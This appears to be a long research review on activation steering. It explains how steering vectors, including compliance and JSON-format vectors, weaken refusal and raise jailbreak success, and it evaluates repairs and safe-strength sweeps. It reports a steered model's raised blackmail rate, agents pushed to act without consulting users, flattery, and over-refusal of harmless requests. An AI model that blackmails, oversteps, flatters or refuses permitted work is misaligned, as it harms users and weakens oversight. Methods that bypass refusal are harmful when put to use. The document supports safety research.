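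Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of harmful answers. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction to how fast harmful answers increased with the vector's strength. In one of the two adversarial versions, overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation between traits in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. On plain requests, it explained 61% to 92% across all six models. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern recurs often enough to be convincing.

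The lines were steeper in larger models, and the researchers conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. This doesn't follow, because cosine similarity leaves out vector length. If two vectors have the same cosine and raw strength, the longer one moves the refusal projection by a different amount. A fair comparison between models would use the shift Δ, divided by the natural spread of refusal projections in each model.

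In the Qwen models, a vector's alignment with the refusal direction also matched its effect on harmless requests. A vector for the model's confidence in its own language skills, which the dataset labels "self-awareness", points against the refusal direction, and false refusals fell as its strength rose. False refusals rose sharply with the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction.

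Steering toward a trait can weaken refusal even when the trait sounds like a safeguard. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. At strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose by 0.7, 16.1 and 43.7 percentage points. Testing only the lowest strength would have shown almost no side effect. Perhaps making a model more willing to accept correction also makes it more willing to follow instructions in general.

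Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, reversing the vector would reverse the effect. That roughly happened in the six-model study, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, Li and Kasneci's three trait vectors raised harmful answers by an average of 36.7 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 13.2 points at −1.5. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even random directions can raise the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Both a push against the refusal direction and strong disturbance of any kind therefore seem to weaken refusal.

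### Steering for ordinary usefulness

Developers are more likely to steer for convenience than for openness or self-awareness. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two convenience vectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They built the first, for compliance, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with an opening that agrees to help and one that refuses. The second made models reply in JSON, a format that software can easily read.

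Both vectors had their intended effects, but they also weakened refusal of harmful requests in all three models. The compliance vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Gemma's share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%. Llama 3 8B refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering. The compliance vector reduced that to zero but raised harmful answers to plain requests from 2% to 38.5%.

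The JSON result is more surprising, because a data format has no obvious link to safety. Steering Llama 2 7B toward JSON raised the share of valid replies from 61% to 74%, but it also raised harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to 11.5%. The software moved each activation just far enough to reach the average projection of prompts that ask for JSON, rather than adding a fixed push. The side effect therefore appeared at a normal level along the JSON direction, and a limit on that projection wouldn't have prevented it.

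Steering also made automated attacks more successful. On 400 harmful requests, one attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. The effect was smaller for two other attacks, but Xiong and colleagues ran them on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's increases of 4 and 6 percentage points amount to two and three extra harmful answers.

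Much of this may come from how the reply begins. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models and found that they differed most in the first few tokens, after which the difference levelled off. Refusals usually open with a few stock words, as Sun and colleagues found in Llama. A JSON reply opens with a bracket instead, and once a reply has begun with something other than a refusal, the model tends to keep answering.

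Their second piece of evidence is weaker. On a two-dimensional t-SNE map of activations from a late layer, about 61% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under compliance steering, and 58% under JSON steering. t-SNE distorts distances, so a boundary drawn on the map may not correspond to anything the model uses. The two percentages are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector did more harm.

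A later version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that these weaken safeguards too.

### Steering against over-refusal

A developer who wants fewer false refusals can try to protect genuine ones at the same time. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether this works, using requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They ask three questions about how specific the steering is:

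- **General specificity:** does the model keep its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability?
- **Control specificity:** does it still refuse requests that are plainly harmful?
- **Robust specificity:** does it still refuse them when the wording is adversarial?

The study compared five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the data used to make the steering vectors included refusals of harmful requests, so that steering would not change those refusals. The table shows results for the standard method, which uses the difference between two averages. The safety scores come from a model trained to detect harmful content, and a score of 100% means it found none.

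| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General specificity mostly held, with one clear exception: a different method cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Control specificity also mostly held, though the two Llama models lost up to 10 points. Robust specificity failed in every model, and the methods that got models to answer the largest number of alarming-sounding requests tended to reduce safety the most.

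This is roughly what we would expect from the pharmacy example. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial wording moves the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones. Steering toward compliance then moves many of them far enough that the model no longer refuses. The researchers had also chosen each steering strength by how well the model separated harmless requests from plainly worded harmful ones, so the tuning could not have revealed the problem.

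One of the five methods addresses overlap by finding a direction for false refusal, making it perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal, and removing the resulting direction from the activations. Safety on adversarial requests still fell by 9 to 25 points, though usually by less than with the standard method, so making the direction perpendicular to one refusal direction isn't enough to protect safety.

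### Side effects on other behaviours

Refusal is one of many behaviours that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, built a benchmark to measure such side effects, which they call entanglement. It covers 17 datasets in seven areas, including social behaviour, political views, bias and reasoning. They steered three models toward less hallucination, less bias or more harmful answers, using five methods, and then measured everything else:

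entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The average covers all the datasets outside the area being steered. Squaring gives large changes more weight. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is 10, the same as if all four had changed by 10. Improvements also count as side effects, so entanglement measures how much a vector disturbs a model but not whether the result is worse.

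Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements. Reasoning changed the least, with entanglement below 2% whichever area was steered. Developers most often use reasoning tests to check that steering has done no harm, but these tests were the least sensitive measure here.

The direction of a side effect could differ between models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. Siu and colleagues tried steering only when a prompt seemed to need it, which usually reduced entanglement. Even then, steering Llama against these hallucinations weakened refusal and made the model more openly biased.

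### Adding a trait vector during training

Side effects on refusal can remain after steering stops. Fine-tuning a model on data that shows a trait normally teaches it the trait. In preventative steering, developers add the trait's vector during fine-tuning so that the weights shift less toward the trait, then remove the vector before anyone uses the model. Earlier work had recommended this approach because it preserves MMLU scores.

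In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what it does to refusal. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed hallucination or sycophancy, with the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 to 3. These are the results for hallucination:

| Model | Harmful answers, strength 0 | Harmful answers, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
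|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Harmful answers fell by 39 to 85 points. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points across strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. The vector did far less to prevent hallucination than to preserve refusal. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model.

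The change was an improvement partly because the starting point was so bad. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data gave many more harmful answers than those trained on sycophancy data (61% against 8% in Llama, for example). The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. If the hallucination vector points against refusal, adding it during training weakens refusal as well as causing hallucination, so training changes the weights less to produce either effect. Tang and colleagues didn't measure this overlap, so the explanation is a conjecture.

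For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and their direction varied across the safety tests. In Qwen2.5 14B, the share of harmful answers did not change on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on a second, and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. In Llama, it rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the first test and fell slightly on the third. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

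### Why removing the refusal component is a weak repair

If overlap causes the harm, the obvious repair is to subtract it from the vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In the example at the start, v · r is 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2. Subtracting (v · r)r from v leaves a vector of length about 3.8 that doesn't change the refusal projection.

In the six-model study, most of the harm remained after this repair, which reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci tested the repair again with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness at a strength of 1. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the three traits and over plain requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt. The last row shows their own method.

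| Setting | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal component undid about 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 13% and 15% in the other two models. In Llama's worst case, the rate stayed at about 51%.

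Overlap with the refusal direction predicts the harm well, but removing that overlap does little to reduce the harm. Two explanations are possible, and both could be true. A vector that points against the measured refusal direction may also point against other directions that matter for safety, so the cosine would predict the damage well but account for only part of it. Later layers may also restore what the repair removed, because they transform the rest of the vector in ways that affect refusal again.

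### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci's alternative keeps the subtraction but doesn't assume that the known refusal direction is the right one to subtract. They call it CAST, although it is unrelated to the selective steering method of the same name that Kwon and colleagues tested. It searches for a direction u as follows:

1. Start with a random u, subtract the trait vector's projection onto it, and stretch the result back to the original length.
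2. Steer with the new vector and measure three losses: how much less likely refusal words become on harmful requests, how far the steered behaviour departs from what the original vector produced, and how much more likely refusal words become on harmless requests.
3. Adjust u to reduce the first loss while keeping the second below a small limit and the third at or below zero. Whenever a limit is broken, its weight in the calculation goes up.
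4. Repeat until the losses settle, which takes about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for the smaller models.

On average, the repaired vectors shifted the traits 105% as much as the original vectors did in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% as much in Llama and 88% as much in Qwen2.5 14B. They also worked against three kinds of adversarial prompt that the search hadn't used. The limit on false refusals was necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for corrigibility in Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points, and when they dropped both limits, false refusals rose by 50 points.

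The repaired vectors are much safer than the originals, but they can still be unsafe, and averages obscure this. Averaged across the three traits, they never raised harmful answers by more than 4.6 points. But for corrigibility in Llama at a strength of 1.5, they raised harmful answers by 7.1 points on plain requests and 12.5 points on one kind of adversarial prompt, compared with 43.7 and 47.2 points before the repair.

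Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results support the practical claim that one can find a vector with most of the benefit and little of the harm, but they don't quite show that the method only removes a harmful part. Removing that part alone should return the rate of harmful answers to the unsteered level. In Qwen2.5 7B, the repaired vectors usually pushed the rate below that level, whether the steering was positive or negative. In Qwen2.5 14B, they did so consistently only when the steering was negative. The search rewards any extra refusal of harmful requests, at both positive and negative strengths, so it probably also adds some protection.

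Removing more than one direction didn't improve the repair overall. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5 7B, removing two directions cut harmful answers a little further but halved the effect on the trait, and removing four or eight was no better than removing one. Choosing the right direction mattered more than how many the repair removed, even though Wang and colleagues had found that refusal in general needs more than five directions.

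The direction to remove also differs between traits. The directions learned for different traits in the same model had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of them and removed the average from a sycophancy vector, the increase in harmful answers fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Developers would therefore need to repeat the search for each new vector, even for a trait as innocuous as conciseness. Steering Qwen2.5 7B toward conciseness raised harmful answers by an average of 8 points when no direction was removed.

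Other repairs build safety into the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, and report that it did less damage than the original in a preliminary test. *OPIUM* searches for a new vector that reproduces the original vector's internal effects where the original works well, and those of a safer reference where the original fails. Any such repair produces a new vector with its own side effects. Xiong and colleagues recommend running safety tests with and without steering before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

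## How to measure the safe range of a trait

Finding a safe range means testing a steered model at many strengths and keeping only the strengths at which it passes every test. Most steering studies look only for the highest strength that leaves the text readable, which guards against breakdown but not against excess or side effects.

### The procedure

Suppose an operator wants to steer the pharmacy's bot toward caution, and the bot can now change customers' orders as well as answer questions. The work has six steps:

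1. Describe too little and too much of the trait as things the bot does. Too little caution might mean cancelling an order without checking with the customer. Too much might mean refusing to say whether ibuprofen goes with food.
2. Record each strength in units that others can compare, as both a relative strength η and a number of standard deviations.
3. Test strengths in both directions, including zero, in small steps. A behaviour can peak between two strengths that both look safe.
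4. At each strength, measure the trait, coherence, ability and side effects on the same prompts. Some of the ability tests should play no part in choosing the vector or layer, and the side-effect tests should include disguised harmful requests as well as plain ones.
5. Set a limit for each measurement before seeing the results, so that nobody can move a limit to suit a favourite strength.
6. Keep the strengths that meet all the limits, and record how much of the trait the bot showed at each of them.

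The first step needs care because an agent that oversteps would get full marks under a scoring guide that describes only the high end of autonomy. Zeng and colleagues describe both ends of each of their 53 traits, and for some traits they add a warning about the high end. They describe an autonomous agent as one that works out its next step without prompting but "risks overstepping", and an agent with too little autonomy as one that waits for explicit instructions.

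The last two steps can be written as a formula. Let f_k(α) be the rate of failure on test k at strength α, and L_k the highest rate the operator will accept. The safe strengths are then

S = {α : f_k(α) ≤ L_k for every k}

A weighted average of the tests would be simpler, but it would let very fluent answers make up for leaked medical records. S can have gaps or be empty. If it is empty, no strength of that vector is safe, and the operator needs a different vector or method.

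### Rules based on coherence

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for sparse autoencoder features that could make GPT-4o give malicious answers. They first steered with 1,000 features at 0.4 times the typical activation size. They then tried the 40 features with the strongest effect at fifteen strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

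This rule suits their purpose because the strongest steering that leaves answers readable shows most clearly what a feature does. It would be a poor way to configure a product, since it picks a strength close to the point where answers break down and could give nonsense to one customer in ten. The rule also doesn't detect when a trait becomes excessive but answers stay coherent. The grader called an answer incoherent if much of it was ungrammatical or made no sense, and it labeled refusals separately, so a bot that refused every request could pass.

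*Steer Like the LLM* describes a binary search for the steering strength that produces a target coherence score. The search begins with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If coherence is above the target, it continues with the upper half of the interval, and otherwise with the lower half. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.01 wide. The method then estimates the trait score at the target coherence by interpolating between the results with the nearest coherence scores above and below the target.

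This compares steering methods fairly because each is allowed the same loss of coherence, but the result depends heavily on the coherence target. With a standard steering vector in Qwen2.5 7B, the average trait score was 74.8 out of 100 at a coherence of 80, but only 34.8 when the steered model had to be as coherent as a prompted one. An average coherence of 80 can also hide serious failures, because a fifth of the answers could score zero if the rest scored 100. Under the judge's instructions, even a completely incorrect answer can score 100, so a fluent reply with the wrong dose would raise the vector's coherence score.

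Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the steering strength in two stages. The first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. The second searches below that strength for the setting that expresses the concept most strongly within a quality limit, such as a maximum increase in loss. This limit is better than checking only for coherence, because loss starts to rise (with the square of the strength) well before the text becomes unreadable. But the method still maximizes the trait within that limit.

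Scaling steering strength to activation size still doesn't give one safe number for all cases. Wang and colleagues started at 0.4 because, in their experience, it usually changed behaviour and kept the model coherent. Sofroniew and colleagues more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate at only 0.05, an eighth of that strength. The models, vectors and tests all differ, so neither figure can be used to predict the other. But anyone who began testing Claude at 0.4 would have started far above the strength that caused this increase.

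These rules are all for finding an upper limit. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a lower limit. For each of several hundred features related to refusal, they found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need less steering. This helped rank features before any experiment, but didn't predict the strength each one needed.

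Their software recognised refusals by keywords and caught only 57.5% of them, so the true minimum strengths are probably lower. It also discarded garbled answers, about 24% of the total at one layer, before calculating the refusal rate, so a strength could count as effective even if much of its output was unusable. A 10-point change shows only that steering has begun to work. The lower end of a safe range should be the point where the model has enough of the trait, which depends on what happens when it has too little.

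### An invented sweep

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe the pharmacy's bot when steered along a caution vector at a range of strengths, each given as a fraction of the average activation length. "Hasty actions" are changes the bot made to an order without a necessary check, and "records revealed" are answers that disclosed another customer's prescriptions.

| Strength | Caution score | Incoherent answers | Harmless requests refused | Hasty actions | Accuracy lost (points) | Records revealed |
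|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 30 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 41 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 52 | 1% | 3% | 4% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 61 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.15 | 72 | 4% | 16% | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| 0.20 | 83 | 9% | 41% | 1% | 5 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 78 | 27% | 58% | 1% | 14 | 6% |
| Limit | | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3 | 2% |

For steering toward caution, every strength from 0 to 0.20 meets the coherence limit. However, a strength of 0 fails the limit on hasty actions, and strengths of 0.15 and 0.20 fail the limit on refusing harmless requests. The safe range is therefore 0.05 to 0.10, which corresponds to caution scores of 52 to 61.

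OpenAI's rule would choose 0.20, where the bot refuses 41% of harmless requests. The two-stage rule, with the accuracy limit as its quality budget, would choose 0.15, where the bot refuses 16%. Both rules work as designed, but neither includes a test for too much caution.

The ends of the range are less certain than they look in the table. The refusal rate passes 5% somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and the operator hasn't tested any settings between those two, or between 0.05 and 0.10. Extra tests at 0.025, 0.075 and 0.125 would help to locate the limits. If 0.075 passed, it would be a sensible setting because it is well away from both ends.

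The number of prompts matters too. If the 4% refusal rate at 0.10 came from 200 requests, the bot refused eight of them, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 8%. The true rate could therefore be well above the limit. If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the operator would need about 2,000 requests to bring the top of the interval just below 5%. As a rule of thumb, seeing no failures in n independent trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. If none of 100 conversations leaks a record, the true rate could still be 3%.

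### A range on a direction is not a range on a trait

The invented sweep produces a safe range of steering strengths, 0.05 to 0.10, and a safe range of caution scores, 52 to 61. The strengths apply only to that vector at that layer. The scores describe behaviour, so they might also hold for another vector or a prompt. But if a second vector reaches a caution score of 75 without trouble, the upper limit of 61 came from the first vector and not from the trait.

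*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, March 2026) shows how much a vector's effects can differ from the trait it is named after. Yap built vectors for five traits of an AI agent in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a simple classifier on sparse autoencoder features to separate prompts that call for the trait from prompts that discourage it, then converted the classifier's weights into a vector.

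The model then did 50 tasks with tools for running code, searching the web, reading and writing files, and asking the user questions. The "autonomy" score recorded whether the model finished a task without asking the user anything, and the "tool use" score counted its other tool calls. The table gives the change in each score at a strength of 2 as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.8 or more usually count as large.

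| Vector | Change in "autonomy" | Change in "tool use" |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to consult the user, and none affected its own trait more than every other trait. Yap concludes that they mostly act on one "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting alone. Yet the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086. Such comparisons mean little between vectors from different layers, as most of these were, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a similarity of only −0.065. Directions that look unrelated inside a model can thus change its behavior in much the same way.

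The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it looks from the first column. The persistence and risk vectors have the highest autonomy scores, but they mostly stopped the model from asking questions without leading it to do anything else. A model that does nothing never asks questions, so it scores as fully autonomous. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector stopped every tool call in all 50 tasks. The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors are better evidence, because they also led the model to take more actions.

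The most surprising result is that steering toward deference made the model consult the user less. The definition may explain this, because Yap's examples of deference involved taking instructions literally, avoiding challenges and holding back suggestions. An agent that does exactly what it is told may well ask fewer questions. The vector could then be working as intended, while the score measures something other than this kind of deference.

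The vectors encouraged different kinds of action. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. With the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% of the calls were web searches. An operator who wanted more searching might find a strength that produces the right number of searches, but the agent would also rarely check with its user. The safe range for tool use therefore also needs a limit on unapproved actions.

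The usable strengths also differed between vectors. The autonomy vector worked at strengths 2 and 3, while the deference vector worked at 2 but stopped all tool calls at 3. The tool-use vector failed at 1 and 2 but worked at 3. The share of tasks with no tool calls, which Yap used as a rough measure of breakdown, rose from 38% without steering to 52% at 1 and 58% at 2, then fell to 26% at 3. A binary search that tested 2 first would have moved to lower strengths and missed 3.

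Safe ranges measured for each trait alone may also not hold when an operator steers two traits together. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the highest strength they had used for each alone. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points below the best they had reached separately. None of these pairs included a trait that the unsteered model already showed strongly. An operator who wants a bot to be both humorous and assertive would need to test combinations of the two strengths, which multiplies the number of tests.

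### Who sets the limits

Measurements show how often a bot refuses harmless requests, but deciding how often is too often requires weighing the harm done by each kind of mistake. In the invented sweep, suppose a hasty action does five times as much harm as a refused harmless request, and the bot has equally many chances to make each mistake. Per 100 chances of each kind, the total harm is 23 units at a strength of 0.05, 14 at 0.10 and 21 at 0.15, so 0.10 is best. If the bot behaves the same way but a hasty action does twenty times as much harm as a refusal, the totals become 83, 44 and 36, and 0.15 is best.

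The limits should therefore vary with the task. A recipe bot can do little damage by acting quickly, so it needs less caution than a pharmacy's bot. An agent that can delete a company's database needs more caution, even if it stops to ask about many harmless commands. The operator knows the task but may not be the one harmed by the model's mistakes. A customer who can't get an answer about her medicine might set a different limit from a company worried about lawsuits.

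Experts can help set the limits. In their July 2026 audit, Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist to judge 17 traits that a chatbot might show when talking to a patient. The psychologist, who hadn't seen the steering results, marked seven as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models already showed six of the seven strongly without steering, including empathy and trustworthiness. The seventh was an exploratory stance, in which the chatbot asks open questions and works with the patient to make sense of the answers. The psychologist called this desirable only in moderation.

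A bot with too little of this trait jumps to conclusions, while one with too much might keep asking a patient open questions when she needs practical help that evening. Several of the undesirable traits look like good traits taken too far. Excessive validation resembles empathy without any challenge, and referring people to a professional too readily resembles too much caution. An operator who kept increasing empathy could end up with excessive validation, though the audit didn't test this.

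The audit doesn't give a number for "moderation", because the psychologist judged whole traits rather than answers at different strengths. A follow-up study could show clinicians answers generated at a range of steering strengths, in random order and with the strengths hidden, and ask whether each shows too little of the trait, too much or about the right amount. The safe range would be the strengths at which most clinicians chose "about the right amount". The study would need several clinicians, since they may disagree about what counts as moderate.

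Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude toward positive emotions led to flattery, while steering it away from them led to harshness. They suggest that, when training models, developers aim for a balanced emotional profile like that of a "trusted advisor", who disagrees honestly but warmly. They say they are highly uncertain about the best approach.

A single steering vector may not be able to make a model act like a trusted advisor, who is neither harsh nor flattering. If flattery rises above its limit before harshness falls below its own, no steering strength satisfies both limits. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore mention a second option, separating sycophancy from emotion so that a model can become warmer without agreeing more. For steering, this would mean finding a different vector, which would be better than balancing harshness against flattery with the current one.

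Steering needs an upper limit even for traits that some people would say cannot be taken too far. It is hard to see how a bot could lie too rarely, for example, but a strong enough push along an honesty vector can still damage the model or change other behaviours. For such a trait, the limit would come entirely from breakdown and side effects, and a better vector could raise it.

### Why one sweep is not enough

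A range that is safe on average can be unsafe for an important group of prompts. Suppose strengths from 0.05 to 0.10 are safe for most of the bot's conversations, but only strengths from 0 to 0.05 are safe for questions about overdoses, which already make the bot cautious. If overdose questions were rare, they would hardly change the average over all conversations. Measuring each group separately would show that 0.05 is the only strength that is safe for both. If the ranges didn't overlap, no fixed strength would be safe for both.

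The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Khan and colleagues' tests of Gemma 2 2B, 12 of 100 features failed to raise refusals by 10 points at layer 20, and 27 failed at layer 22. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, 2 of 75 failed at layer 20 and 46 of 100 at layer 36. They did not scale steering strength to the size of the activations, so larger activations in later layers may explain part of the difference. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, but at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

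Two versions of the same model may differ less than these models do, but further training still changes the activations, on which both the vector and the units depend. It can also change how cautious the model is before steering. If a new version of the pharmacy's bot starts with a caution score of 55 instead of 41, the old push could take it past the upper limit even if the vector works as before. The operator should therefore repeat the sweep for each new version.

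The safe range also depends on which tokens the software steers. In Yap's study, the autonomy vector at a strength of 2 had a clear effect when applied to the prompt alone or to both the prompt and the model's output, but no detectable effect when applied only to the output. Other models may behave differently because this one has an unusual design, in which most layers carry forward a running summary of the text.

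Short tests can miss failures that build up over a long run. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, 2026) made an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B continuously extends a sea story from its own earlier text, while steering moves the story between calm and storm. They chose the steering layers and strengths by testing single continuations for intensity and coherence. In runs of 529 passages, another model classified 65% as degenerate under their simplest steering method, compared with 50% without steering.

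Most of the failures came from the long run itself, and "degenerate" included readable passages that had drifted away from the story. But steering added to the problem, and degenerate passages tend to lead to more of them. Without any intervention, 82% of new passages were acceptable when the preceding ten were, but only 28% were when the preceding ten were all degenerate. Tests of a bot that handles long conversations need to be as long as those conversations.

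Repeating a sweep on the same prompts can give different results because a model's words are sampled at random. Khan and colleagues ran each condition one to four times. Zeng and colleagues didn't fix the random seed for all their sampling and kept the individual scores for only 22 of the 53 traits, so most of their gains are single estimates. One of the models they tested also served as the judge. In Yap's study, the main effect of the autonomy vector on tool calls was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.43 from 50 tasks. This shows that the vector works, but the interval is too wide to place a limit precisely.

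Repeating the sweep with the same prompts would show how much the results vary by chance. Using new prompts would show whether the results hold for other questions, and rebuilding the vector from different examples would show whether they depend on the original examples. An operator could then keep only the steering strengths that pass in every sweep.

Measuring the safe range takes a lot of computing. Zeng and colleagues needed about 13 hours on one graphics processor for each trait to test six strengths at each of five layers. At that rate, three repeats of a sweep with 15 strengths at a single layer would take about 20 hours, before any tests of ability or side effects. The operator can reduce this time by starting with a quick, coarse sweep and using coherence rules to eliminate the strengths that break the model, then running the longer tests only on those that remain.

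## Methods that keep a trait within its range

A fixed push can't keep a trait within a safe range, because it moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it starts. Several newer methods measure where an activation lies and adjust how far they move it, and they prevent breakdown better than a fixed push does. But most tests involve models that show too little of a good trait, so there is much less evidence on whether these methods can prevent too much of one.

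### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates a chatbot's usual character, which they call the Assistant, from the other characters it can play. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as follows:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all.
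3. For each role, they averaged the activations over the responses that played it. They did the same for the model's ordinary responses as the Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the Assistant's average. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

A similar direction also emerges from comparing the roles without singling out the Assistant. The roles differ most along a line from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the Assistant is close to the evaluators and consultants. At the middle layer of each model, this line had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis.

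Models move along the axis during a conversation. In simulations, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. When the researchers asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question, the farther the model was from the Assistant end after the first turn, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

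### Activation capping

Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far from the Assistant end. At each chosen layer, the software applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation onto it, and τ is the limit. Suppose τ = 5. For a projection of 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the software adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. For a projection of 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes.

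To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses, in which the models acted as the Assistant or as someone else. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average projection of the Assistant's own responses. (That is a surprisingly low rank for a character near one end of the axis. Perhaps the roles fall in a different order at the later layers, where the cap works.)

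If the Assistant's responses are spread evenly around their average, a limit near that average would make the software adjust about half of them, mostly by small amounts. Many of these would be ordinary answers. Capping would then intervene more often than Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research, which describes a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

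Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona willing to do harm and then asked it a harmful question. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary), which would still leave about a quarter to a third of the attacks working. Scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

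The researchers chose the layers and the limit using results from these same tests, so the figures probably somewhat overstate the benefit. They also replayed a few long conversations with capping turned on. In one, a simulated user had become convinced that Qwen was waking up, and the uncapped model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The capped model hedged instead. The replay kept the user's original messages, so it can't show how the user would have responded to better answers.

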